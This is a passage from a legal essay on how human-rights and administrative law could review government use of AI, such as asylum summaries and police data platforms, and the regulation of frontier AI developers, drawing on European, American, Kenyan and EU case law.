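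*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) explains why the usual audits work less well on general-purpose models. A public body that trains a model for one task controls the data and can test the result. With a general-purpose model, it may rely on the developer's benchmarks without testing the model on its own tasks. New York City's business chatbot, which ran on such models, wrongly suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Rystrøm and colleagues think that agents also need monitoring while they run, because responsibility lies in a series of actions rather than one output. The end-to-end safeguards in *Big Brother Watch* are the closest thing courts have to such a requirement.

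Updates also make review harder. Hesse's law requires police to log who uses the platform, but not how the software processes the data. After an update, nobody may be able to reproduce an earlier result. Kurz and colleagues want police to record which version and settings were in use at any time. They also doubt that anyone can reliably decide which updates are "substantial" and so require a hearing with the data protection commissioner. A developer that hosts its own model can change it without the police noticing. Developers often offer dated versions that stay fixed for a while, so a police force can insist on one and test its replacement before switching.

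The supplier may also hold the evidence a court needs. In Bridges, one company withheld the make-up of its training data. The asylum summaries involve at least three companies, since the OpenAI model runs on Microsoft's platform and Amazon's cloud stores the data (Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026)). The Home Office itself has also refused to disclose the prompt, the written instructions the model is given for summarising an interview.

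Dependence on a supplier can also distort the proportionality test. Kurz and colleagues describe how proprietary formats make it slow and expensive for police in Hesse to leave Palantir, whose staff maintain the system. The force's chief digital officer has warned of a "large capability gap" without the company. An authority in that position can truthfully say that no milder method would be equally effective in the short term. A court should be wary of this argument, because the authority created the dependence when it bought the product. It could reasonably ask what alternatives the authority considered then.

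### When a summary shapes the decision

A human officer makes the final decision in the police example, and the Home Office relies on the same point in its defence. Norris (2026), the minister responsible for asylum, told Parliament in *Asylum* that caseworkers cannot use the summarisation tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion commissioned by Open Rights Group, argues that having a human make the decision does not remove the risk, because the tools write new text and can leave out a fact that would have won the case. Its lawyers found no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material, and no references in the summaries for checking statements against the transcript. Applicants do not learn that the Home Office used AI, and they cannot correct the summary.

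The disagreement is partly about what caseworkers do in practice, and neither side has shown what that is. If they read every transcript in full, a flawed summary does less harm, but the tool also saves less time. The Home Office could settle much of this question by recording how long caseworkers spend on each transcript and how often they correct the summary.

Article 3 ECHR allows no balancing, so an asylum claimant would not normally argue that removal to torture was disproportionate. The opinion instead relies on the state's duty to assess the risk independently and rigorously. It accepts that AI can be compatible with this duty if there are proper safeguards and a person makes the decision. It also relies on duties from English public law, including a duty to investigate the tools' accuracy before using them, and argues that applicants have a right to be told about the AI and to see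 the summary. A claimant could win on any of these points without a ruling on proportionality.

In a 2023 data protection case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, even though the lender makes the formal decision. EU law on police data contains a similar rule. By analogy, an AI-generated police summary could count as the decision if detectives nearly always follow it, though a two-page text gives them more to assess than a single score does.

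*A New Operating System of the State* (Mühlhoff, 2026) summarises a broader argument about Palantir's platforms that Mühlhoff made with the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier. They argue that such software affects which information officials see. This effect is hard to review in court, because a judge can examine a sentence that misled a caseworker more easily than a file the caseworker never saw.

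### What each side would need to bring

| Issue | What a claimant could use | What a prudent authority should have |
|---|---|---|
| Did the system affect the claimant? | A request for their data, or an official letter that repeats an error | Logs of each question, the agent's searches and the files it opened |
| What may the system do? | A vague policy, or the lack of one | A published policy on files, crimes, users and prohibited uses |
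| Does it work? | Mistakes in their own case, published pilot results | Tests on its own files, including what the summaries left out |
| Would something milder do? | A narrower system elsewhere | A comparison with ordinary searches and smaller sets of files |
| Has it changed? | Different answers to the same question | The version, settings and instructions in use on the day, and new tests after each change |
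| Can anyone check the supplier? | A request for disclosure | A contract that allows independent testing and lets a court see the results |

Many claimants would fail because they could not prove that the government had used a model on them. The European Court of Human Rights has partly solved this problem for secret surveillance. Under *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a person can sometimes challenge a secret power without proving that the authorities used it on them, particularly if national remedies are weak. It is unclear whether a court would extend this to searches of police files, but the reasoning fits because people have no way of noticing such a search.

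A claimant who could show a real mistake would also do well to challenge the force's policy as a whole. Bridges left open whether a court reviewing a whole policy should count its effect on everyone, and Thompson and Carlo never argued proportionality. A claim that combined a real mistake with a challenge to the policy would force judges to decide that question.

Internal documents could help a court. Colbert and Chowdhury report that Bedfordshire Police, in memos on its Palantir project, acknowledged a "medium risk" that the system would process data for purposes that are neither necessary nor proportionate. This does not prove a violation, because authorities are supposed to identify risks before they reduce them, but a court would expect to see what the force did about the risk. In its assessment of a Palantir tool for monitoring its own staff, the Metropolitan Police recorded that it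 was still assessing whether the processing was necessary.

The authority does not have to prove that its model never makes mistakes, and officers who read thousands of files by hand also miss things. A fair test would compare the model with the officers on the same cases. GFF complains that the German government has produced no evidence that its proposed police powers would be effective. Courts have tolerated a lack of evidence for new tools, but an authority that kept the records listed in the table could show after a year or two whether its model was effective.

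### The American approach

US courts have no general proportionality test, and people who challenge government algorithms there have relied on due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure before the state takes away someone's life, liberty or property. *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2022) describes two successful cases. In West Virginia, a proprietary algorithm cut a severely disabled woman's Medicaid funds from $130,000 to $72,000, and the court objected that nobody could tell which factors it used. In Houston, teachers challenged secret software that scored their performance and had led to some of them losing their jobs. The judge held that if a public body makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. Both rulings resemble the SyRI judgment in their treatment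 of secrecy, but neither court had to ask whether the state needed the software or could have used something less intrusive. A due process claim also requires a loss, so it would give little help to a witness whose file a police agent had merely opened.

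## Could human-rights review reach the companies that build frontier models?

A police force that lets an AI agent search its files is a public authority, so people it harms can sue it. But private companies make most of the decisions about frontier models, including what to train, which dangers to test for and when to release. Human-rights treaties bind states, so nobody can take OpenAI or Google to the European Court of Human Rights. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law obliges states to guard against human extinction from AI, but accept that the treaties place no such duty on companies.

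In other fields, lawyers have found ways around this obstacle by suing states for failing to control private companies, asking courts to apply constitutional rights between private parties, and using voluntary human-rights standards to interpret ordinary liability law. No court appears to have applied any of these approaches to catastrophic risk from AI, and scholars have written little about it. The best guidance comes from cases about a rubbish tip, mudslides, climate change and social media.

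### The duty to control dangerous activities

On 28 April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Ümraniye, a district of Istanbul, and the waste buried slum houses nearby. Thirty-nine people died, nine of them close relatives of Maşallah Öneryıldız. An expert report had warned the authorities about the tip almost two years earlier. The Turkish government argued that it had no duty to act without an immediate danger, and that Öneryıldız had chosen to build illegally beside a tip.

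The leading judgment is *Öneryildiz v. Turkey* (2004), in which the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled for the applicant. It held that the right to life in Article 2 ECHR obliges states to protect people as well as not to kill them, and that this positive obligation covers any activity, "whether public or not". For dangerous activities, a state must regulate licensing, setting-up, operation, security and supervision, and must make everyone involved take practical steps to protect the public. It must also tell people about the danger and have a procedure for finding faults and mistakes. If people die, it must investigate, and it may have to prosecute officials who fully understood the danger and ignored it. A statute on frontier AI could follow this list almost item by item.

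In *Budayeva v. Russia* (2008), the Court applied the duty to a natural hazard. Mudslides hit the town of Tyrnauz in the Caucasus in July 2000, after the authorities had left damaged protective dams unrepaired and set up no proper warning system. The Court found a violation, though it gave states more latitude over natural disasters than over dangers people create. Druzin and colleagues infer that a threat to life need not come from a human being, so the duty would extend to an AI system that had escaped human control. A state could hardly claim the extra latitude, since people build AI systems.

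According to *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a Council of Europe handbook on AI, states' positive obligations may also require them to assess the risks that AI systems pose to human rights.

The tip and the mudslides were known hazards in known places. When someone threatens a particular person, the Strasbourg court asks whether the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a real and immediate risk to that person's life. Nobody can say whom a future model will endanger, or when. Druzin and colleagues reply that the right to life now extends beyond this test. They cite a general comment by the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main UN treaty on civil and political rights. The comment covers reasonably foreseeable threats even if nobody dies, and it endorses a precautionary approach to environmental damage.

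They also cite the committee's 2022 decision on a complaint by Torres Strait Islanders, in which it considered what rising seas might do to their islands in ten to fifteen years. That case helps them less than they suggest, because the committee found no violation of the right to life on the grounds that Australia still had time to act. The islanders won only on their rights to private and family life and to their culture. A government could likewise argue that it still has time to act on future AI systems. That argument is weakest where waiting would make the harm irreversible, which is what Druzin and colleagues fear.

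### The Swiss climate case

KlimaSeniorinnen is a Swiss association of more than 2,000 women whose average age is 73. Heatwaves are especially dangerous for older women, and the association and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change. In *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held by sixteen votes to one that Switzerland had violated Article 8.

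The judges held that Article 8 includes a right to effective protection by the state from the serious adverse effects of climate change. Switzerland had promised to cut its emissions by 20% between 1990 and 2020 but had cut them by about 11%. Its legislation set no targets for 2025 to 2030, and the government had never worked out how much carbon the country could still emit.

Switzerland argued that its own emissions hardly affected the climate. The Court answered that each state is responsible for its own share and cannot evade that responsibility by pointing to other states. Claimants need only show that reasonable measures "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that they would have prevented the harm.

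This would help a claimant who wanted, say, Britain to regulate Google DeepMind more strictly, since the government could not simply reply that American and Chinese companies will build similar models anyway. But that reply is stronger for AI than for climate. Every tonne of carbon adds to warming, so a national cut always helps a little, whereas a national restriction on AI may achieve almost nothing if another laboratory releases the same dangerous capability three months later. The claimant would do better to focus on dangers specific to the company, such as thieves stealing its model or the company losing control of it.

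### What a claimant would have to prove about frontier AI

| What the Court relied on | Climate change | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable evidence of a serious risk | Reports of the UN's climate panel (IPCC), which no government in the case disputed | Expert reports and surveys that record deep disagreement |
| A state that knew of the risk | Climate treaties and national policy | Official statements, such as the 2023 Bletchley Declaration |
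| A measure that could help | Emission cuts | Testing, security and licensing rules, if a developer works in the country |
| A yardstick for judging the state | Carbon neutrality by about 2050 | No agreed target |
| A suitable claimant | A representative association | Possibly an association, if the Court extends its rule |

The biggest difference is the evidence. The Strasbourg court normally requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, but it relaxes this when only the government has the information, and it allows a claimant to rely on a risk instead of actual damage. In the Swiss case it gave particular weight to the IPCC because the panel has rigorous methods and a procedure for correcting its mistakes. The nearest counterpart for AI is the International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts first published in January 2025 with the support of some thirty countries. According to the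 report, experts disagree widely about whether and when humans might lose control of AI. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war this century. The survey shows that the worry is respectable, but a court would also want evidence for it.

Proving that governments knew of the risk would be easier. A claimant suing Britain would cite two statements from 2023. At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, and the British deputy prime minister told the UN General Assembly that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

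The Court also relied on numbers in the Swiss case. It drew its standard from commitments that the states themselves had made, and could then check whether Switzerland had set targets and met them. No treaty defines how much risk from AI is too much. Katanich's *UN rights chief warns how AI could pose ‘existential risk to humanity’* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the UN Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026 that advanced AI could pose an "existential risk to humanity". The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026) reports that Türk wants the countries that host AI development to agree on things the technology must never do. If they did, judges could measure a government's conduct against that agreement.

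A state that already regulates AI is harder to fault. The EU AI Act's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risk of losing control over a model, so *Artificial Intelligence (AI) as an Existential Threat* goes too far in arguing that the Act has no framework for existential threats. A claim against an EU country would probably have to focus on gaps in the rules, such as models that a developer never releases.

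### Who could bring such a case?

The four Swiss women lost on standing. The Strasbourg system does not allow an *actio popularis*, a claim that anyone may bring in the public interest. Since climate change affects everybody, the judges feared that a generous rule would let the whole population sue over general policy. They therefore set an "especially high" threshold, under which individuals must show intense exposure to climate effects and a pressing need for individual protection because measures to reduce the harm are missing or inadequate. Heatwaves had affected the women's quality of life, but none had a critical condition that ordinary precautions could not relieve.

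Darian Pavli, a judge at the Strasbourg court, reviews the later cases in Verfassungsblog's *KlimaSeniorinnen and its Progeny* (2026). Individual applicants have since failed against Italy, Germany, Austria and Norway. Pavli thinks future applicants will have a better chance if they can show that their government has no workable means of protecting them.

The test would be even harder to meet for individuals worried about AI. If a model could help someone make a dangerous pathogen, everyone in Europe would run roughly the same risk, so nobody's exposure would stand out. A person with a weak immune system is more vulnerable, but would still have to show why that calls for individual protection now. The Court expressly left its ordinary rules in place for people who have already suffered specific damage, so a patient harmed when a cyberattack shut down their hospital would not need to meet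 the climate test. They would still have to connect the attack to a failure of regulation.

The association succeeded because the Court created a separate rule for it. An association can sue if it

- is lawfully established in the country or has standing to act there;
- has the defence of its members' or other affected people's human rights as a dedicated purpose;
- is genuinely qualified and representative to act for people whom climate change threatens.

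An association need not show that any of its members would qualify as a victim. Critics ask how it can represent people who could not sue on their own. Pavli answers that many legal systems already let groups of people who are each slightly affected by a policy challenge its combined effect, for instance in consumer and competition law. On this view, the high threshold for individuals is tolerable because an association can sue on their behalf.

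The Court adopted the rule for climate change, and it is unclear whether it would do the same for AI. Some of its reasons apply well to AI. It stressed that the harm might be irreversible, that future generations cannot speak for themselves, and that such cases are too complex and expensive for one person. But it also relied on reasons that do not carry over, namely the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to justice in environmental matters, and the fact that most European countries already let environmental associations sue. No similar treaty exists for AI. The legal scholar Stoyanova thinks the judgment could matter for other systemic harms with many tangled causes, and AI would fit that description fairly well.

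National courts may be more accessible. The organisations that defeated SyRI sued under Dutch rules on interest groups, without an individual victim. A Dutch foundation could try the same against the Dutch state over frontier models.

The larger difficulty is that most frontier developers are based in the United States and China, and neither country is a party to the ECHR. The United States has ratified the UN treaty on civil and political rights, but it does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee. On the same day as the Swiss judgment, the Strasbourg court dismissed a claim by six young people from Portugal against more than thirty countries, because the applicants were not within the jurisdiction of any except Portugal. A resident of Lisbon could therefore struggle to sue Britain over a model built in London. Druzin and colleagues point to the Inter-American Court of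 Human Rights, which has held that a state can be responsible for serious cross-border environmental damage that starts on its territory. They think this plainly extends to AI, but the Strasbourg court declined to take that approach even for climate change.

### Why a court would review the state less strictly

When a government interferes with a right, a court asks whether it could have interfered less, but when a government is accused of failing to protect people, the court asks whether it did enough, which it could usually have done in many ways. Asking about less intrusive means helps claimants challenge facial recognition or police databases, but it doesn't help them show a failure to protect. Judges avoid imposing an "impossible or disproportionate burden" on the authorities, and say that it is not their job to decide exactly what the state should have done.

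In the Swiss case the court gave states a narrow margin of appreciation over the aims of climate policy and a wide one over the means. Pavli mentions a later decision, *Fliegenschnee*, that the ECHR gives nobody a right to a particular measure such as a ban on selling fossil fuels. The court would probably treat a request for a pause in AI training the same way.

A court might still find that a country with frontier developers had no framework, had failed to enforce the one it had, or had kept its risk studies secret. The Swiss judgment requires states to publish the information that matters for their climate measures and to take the public's views into account. For AI, that could mean publishing what a government's own experts found when they tested a model, except for details that would help an attacker. An order to publish seems the most attainable result, since judges can issue it without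 deciding how dangerous AI is.

Even a complete win in court takes effect slowly. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* notes that the Committee of Ministers found Switzerland's response to the judgment insufficient and asked for another report in 2026.

Druzin and colleagues also argue from proportionality. The right to life forbids states to kill arbitrarily, and killing is arbitrary if it is disproportionate to its aim. No scientific or military aim could justify the end of humanity, so a state that develops AI itself must not cause it. This argument does not settle whether a state may accept a small and unknown chance of extinction in return for likely benefits, which is the point in dispute. Druzin and colleagues quote the law professor John McGinnis, who thinks regulation should wait because the benefits of AI are certain and the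 existential risks speculative. They answer by citing Cass Sunstein, a critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts a margin of safety against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. They leave open what form the regulation should take, which a court would have to decide.

Other work on the subject is only beginning. Sancin, a professor of international law in Ljubljana, introduces a group of papers from a Slovenian research project on AI and the state's duties under the right to life.

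### Rights between private parties

Horizontal effect means that courts apply constitutional rights between private parties. German courts do this indirectly. In 1958 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled for Erich Lüth, who had called for a boycott of a new film by the director of a notorious Nazi propaganda film. The film companies had obtained an order against him under ordinary civil law. The Constitutional Court held that civil judges must interpret private law in the light of basic rights, and that the lower court had not given enough weight to Lüth's freedom of expression.

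In 2018 the same court ruled against a football fan whom private clubs had banned from stadiums across Germany. But it held that a company that opens a venue to the general public, and so controls who can take part in an important area of social life, may not exclude people arbitrarily. The company needs an objective reason and must normally hear the person first. In 2021 Germany's highest civil court relied on basic rights when it held that Facebook must tell users about the removal of a post and let them respond.

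A frontier developer could come under the same rule if people came to depend on its model. Marciniak suggests that a technology company's power over rights is most worrying when its service matters for economic or social life, the service is hard to replace, the company's decisions are opaque, and nobody can effectively review them. All four conditions might hold for a small firm that loses access to the model on which it has built its business. But the German rulings protect people whom a company shuts out, so they give little help to someone who objects to a model's release.

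The Court of Justice applies some EU Charter rights directly between private parties. In 2018 it held that a widow could rely on the Charter to claim payment from her late husband's private employer for his untaken holiday. The dispute must fall within EU law, and the right must be mandatory and unconditional, meaning that it needs no further legislation to make clear what it requires. The ban on discrimination qualifies, so a job applicant could invoke it against a private employer whose software rejected them because of their religion. The right to life would probably not qualify against a developer, since the Charter does not specify what tests a company must run or how securely it must store a model.

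### The Kenyan case against Meta

Kenya's constitution goes further than either. Its bill of rights binds "all State organs and all persons", and anyone may sue to enforce it in the public interest. The most important test of these provisions so far concerns Facebook.

In 2021, during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, threatening posts about Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor in Ethiopia, appeared on Facebook, and attackers killed him. His son, Abrham Meareg, sued Facebook's owner, Meta, in Nairobi, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human-rights researcher who had also faced online hate, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional organisation. They allege that Facebook's recommendation systems amplified violent posts (The Star, *Meta can be sued in Kenya over posts related to Ethiopia violence*, 2025). They want a $2.4 billion fund for victims (allAfrica, *Amnesty Welcomes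 Kenya Court Ruling Allowing $2.4b Lawsuit Against Meta*).

Meta argued that Kenyan courts could not hear a case against a company that was not registered in Kenya. On 3 April 2025 Justice Lawrence Mugambi rejected this argument and refused to strike out the claim. He based jurisdiction on the work of content moderators in Kenya (allAfrica's *Kenya's High Court Affirms Jurisdiction On Meta Violations in Ethiopia*). He found the legal questions so novel that he referred the case to a bench of several judges (Global Freedom of Expression's *Tekle Fisseha Mengistu and Katiba Institute and 1 Others vs Global Witness* (2025)). The courts do not appear to have ruled yet on whether Meta violated anyone's constitutional rights.

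The claim resembles a possible case against a frontier developer in three ways. It challenges the design of a system that the company runs for everyone, not a decision about one user. The harm came through third parties who acted on what the system showed them, as it would if a criminal used a model to plan an attack. The company is also based on another continent. A developer without staff or contractors in Kenya would have a stronger argument on jurisdiction than Meta had, although some AI companies use Kenyan workers to label training data.

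Proving causation will be difficult, because the claimants have to separate the effect of the ranking software from that of the people who wrote the posts and the people who carried out the killing, and Meta holds most of the evidence. If the judges reach proportionality, they will have to work with a constitution that allows limits on rights only by law, and only if the limits are reasonable and justifiable, taking account of less restrictive means. A company that ranks posts does not act under a law, so the judges may have to decide whether its commercial aims can count as a justification at all, and whether it should have used a less harmful way of choosing what people see. No European court has had to solve this problem in this form.

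### Voluntary principles and due-diligence law

Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, companies should avoid causing or contributing to harm to human rights and address it when it occurs. They should look for possible harm in advance, act on what they find and report on it. If they cannot address every harm at once, they should start with the most severe and those that delay would make impossible to remedy. A frontier developer that took this seriously would put catastrophic risks, even unlikely ones, near the top of its list. But as Druzin and colleagues stress, the principles create no legal obligation.

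Courts can give the Guiding Principles some legal force indirectly. In 2021 the Hague District Court ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. It relied on the unwritten duty of care in Dutch liability law and used human rights and the Guiding Principles to interpret that duty. An appeal court overturned the order in 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit its emissions and that human rights help define that duty, but found no scientific consensus on the percentage by which an individual company should cut its emissions. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that had sued, appealed to the Supreme Court.

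A Dutch claimant could argue that a developer breached the same duty by releasing an undertested model. The claim would probably run into the same problem as in the second judgment, because there is even less agreement on what a single AI company must do. The claimant could partly avoid this problem by arguing that a careful developer would at least keep its own published safety commitments.

The EU turned parts of the Guiding Principles into law in its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive of 2024. The directive requires large companies to identify, prevent and reduce harm to human rights and the environment in their own operations, their subsidiaries and much of their supply chain. The rights it lists include life and privacy. After amendments in 2026, it covers EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million.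 It also covers non-EU companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover in the EU. The duties start in July 2029. The amendments also capped fines at 3% of worldwide turnover and removed the common EU rule that would have let victims claim damages, so victims depend on national law.

The directive will therefore reach the biggest technology groups, but perhaps not a specialised developer that earns most of its money in the United States. It also fits AI badly. It covers a product's supply chain, which is useful for addressing the working conditions of data labellers or miners, but it hardly extends to customers, so what a user does with a model largely falls outside it. A developer's own decisions about training and release are part of its operations, so a regulator could in theory ask how the developer had considered the right to life, although nothing in the directive was written with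 that in mind.

### When companies invoke proportionality

Proportionality also protects companies. The EU Charter recognises the freedom to conduct a business in Article 16 and the right to property in Article 17, and the ECHR protects companies' property and freedom of expression as well as people's. A developer could therefore challenge a ban, a licensing scheme or a compulsory delay before release, and the state would have to justify it.

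Freedom to conduct a business is one of the weaker Charter rights. In 2013 the EU Court of Justice said that public authorities may limit it in many ways for the public interest. That case concerned the broadcaster Sky, which had to let competitors show short extracts from football matches for little more than the technical cost. But the Court has also sided with companies. In 2011 it rejected an order that would have made a Belgian internet provider permanently monitor all its customers' traffic for pirated music at its own expense. It found that the order did not fairly balance copyright against the provider's freedom to run its business and its customers' rights to data protection and information. A law that made developers read every conversation with a chatbot could meet the same objection.

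Neither court treats expected future profits as property. A developer therefore has a stronger property claim when the state withdraws its existing model than when the state delays its next one.

Freedom of expression might be the developers' strongest argument, especially for those who publish their models' weights. The Strasbourg court demands "the most careful scrutiny" of measures that stop a publication in advance, and requiring a licence before release resembles such a measure. In the United States, a federal appeals panel held in 1999 that an encryption program's source code was protected speech, though the full court later withdrew the opinion. A government would answer that it restricts a tool because of what the tool can do, regardless of the opinions it expresses. That argument is convincing for a model that can help build a weapon, but would be much less so if the licence depended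 on the political content of the model's answers.

### How EU courts review a precautionary ban

The neonicotinoid cases show how such a challenge is likely to go. Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds, and the growing plant carries them into its pollen and nectar. In 2013, after the European Food Safety Authority reported risks to bees, the European Commission restricted three neonicotinoids that the EU had approved only a few years earlier. It prohibited their use on crops that attract bees, such as oilseed rape, with some exceptions, including greenhouses. The manufacturers, Bayer and Syngenta, challenged the restrictions in court.

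They argued that the science was too uncertain, that the Commission had not waited for better studies, and that milder measures would have protected the bees. They also invoked their right to property and their freedom to conduct a business. The General Court dismissed both cases in May 2018, and the Court of Justice rejected Bayer's appeal in 2021.

As in Pfizer's antibiotic case, the Commission's decision first needed a scientific basis, meaning a risk assessment as complete as the circumstances allowed. The Commission then had to make a political choice about what level of risk was unacceptable, and judges would intervene only if it had made a manifest error. On proportionality, the judges asked whether the restriction was *manifestly* inappropriate to its aim, a test far easier for a regulator to satisfy than the four questions a British court asks of a government that limits a human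 right. The Commission did not have to postpone its measure because new studies were under way. Business freedom and property rights do not entitle companies to keep selling a product regardless of what scientists later discover about it.

On the same day, however, the General Court largely annulled the restrictions on another insecticide, fipronil, in a case brought by the chemical company BASF. The Commission had not compared the consequences of acting with those of doing nothing, as its own guidelines on the precautionary principle required. The court held that the Commission had to follow those guidelines, though the assessment could have been short.

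Druzin and colleagues cite older EU cases to the same effect, including one in which the courts accepted restrictive measures against an uncertain health risk as long as the measures were objective and non-discriminatory. They conclude that precaution would help states defend restrictions on AI.

### Would a frontier developer do better than Bayer?

Article 93 of the AI Act lets the Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and the Commission can fine a provider that does not comply. A developer could challenge these measures in the EU courts.

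Under the pesticide standard, the developer would probably lose if the Commission had tested the model, explained why milder safeguards would not suffice, and considered the effect on users. A withdrawal based only on general warnings about AI would be much more vulnerable to challenge. The pesticide regulator could rely on field studies of bees, but there is no comparable evidence on how often models cause disasters. Still, it would be awkward for a developer to complain about thin evidence when it holds most of the evidence itself.

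The form of the restriction would matter too. A three-month delay for outside testing restricts a company only slightly and produces information. An indefinite ban on training models above a certain size is far more restrictive, and the state would have to review it as knowledge improved, since precautionary measures are in principle provisional. A rule that applied only to foreign developers would raise the suspicion that the EU was protecting its own industry.

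The wide latitude that makes it hard to force a government to regulate AI also makes it hard for companies to stop one that does. Slow litigation also helps the government. Bayer waited almost eight years for a final judgment, and the restriction applied throughout. BASF won after nearly five years. EU judges can suspend a measure while a case is pending, but they seldom do so to prevent a purely financial loss, because money can be repaid later. A frontier model may be out of date within a year, so a developer that wins its case might regain the right to sell the model only after demand for it has gone.
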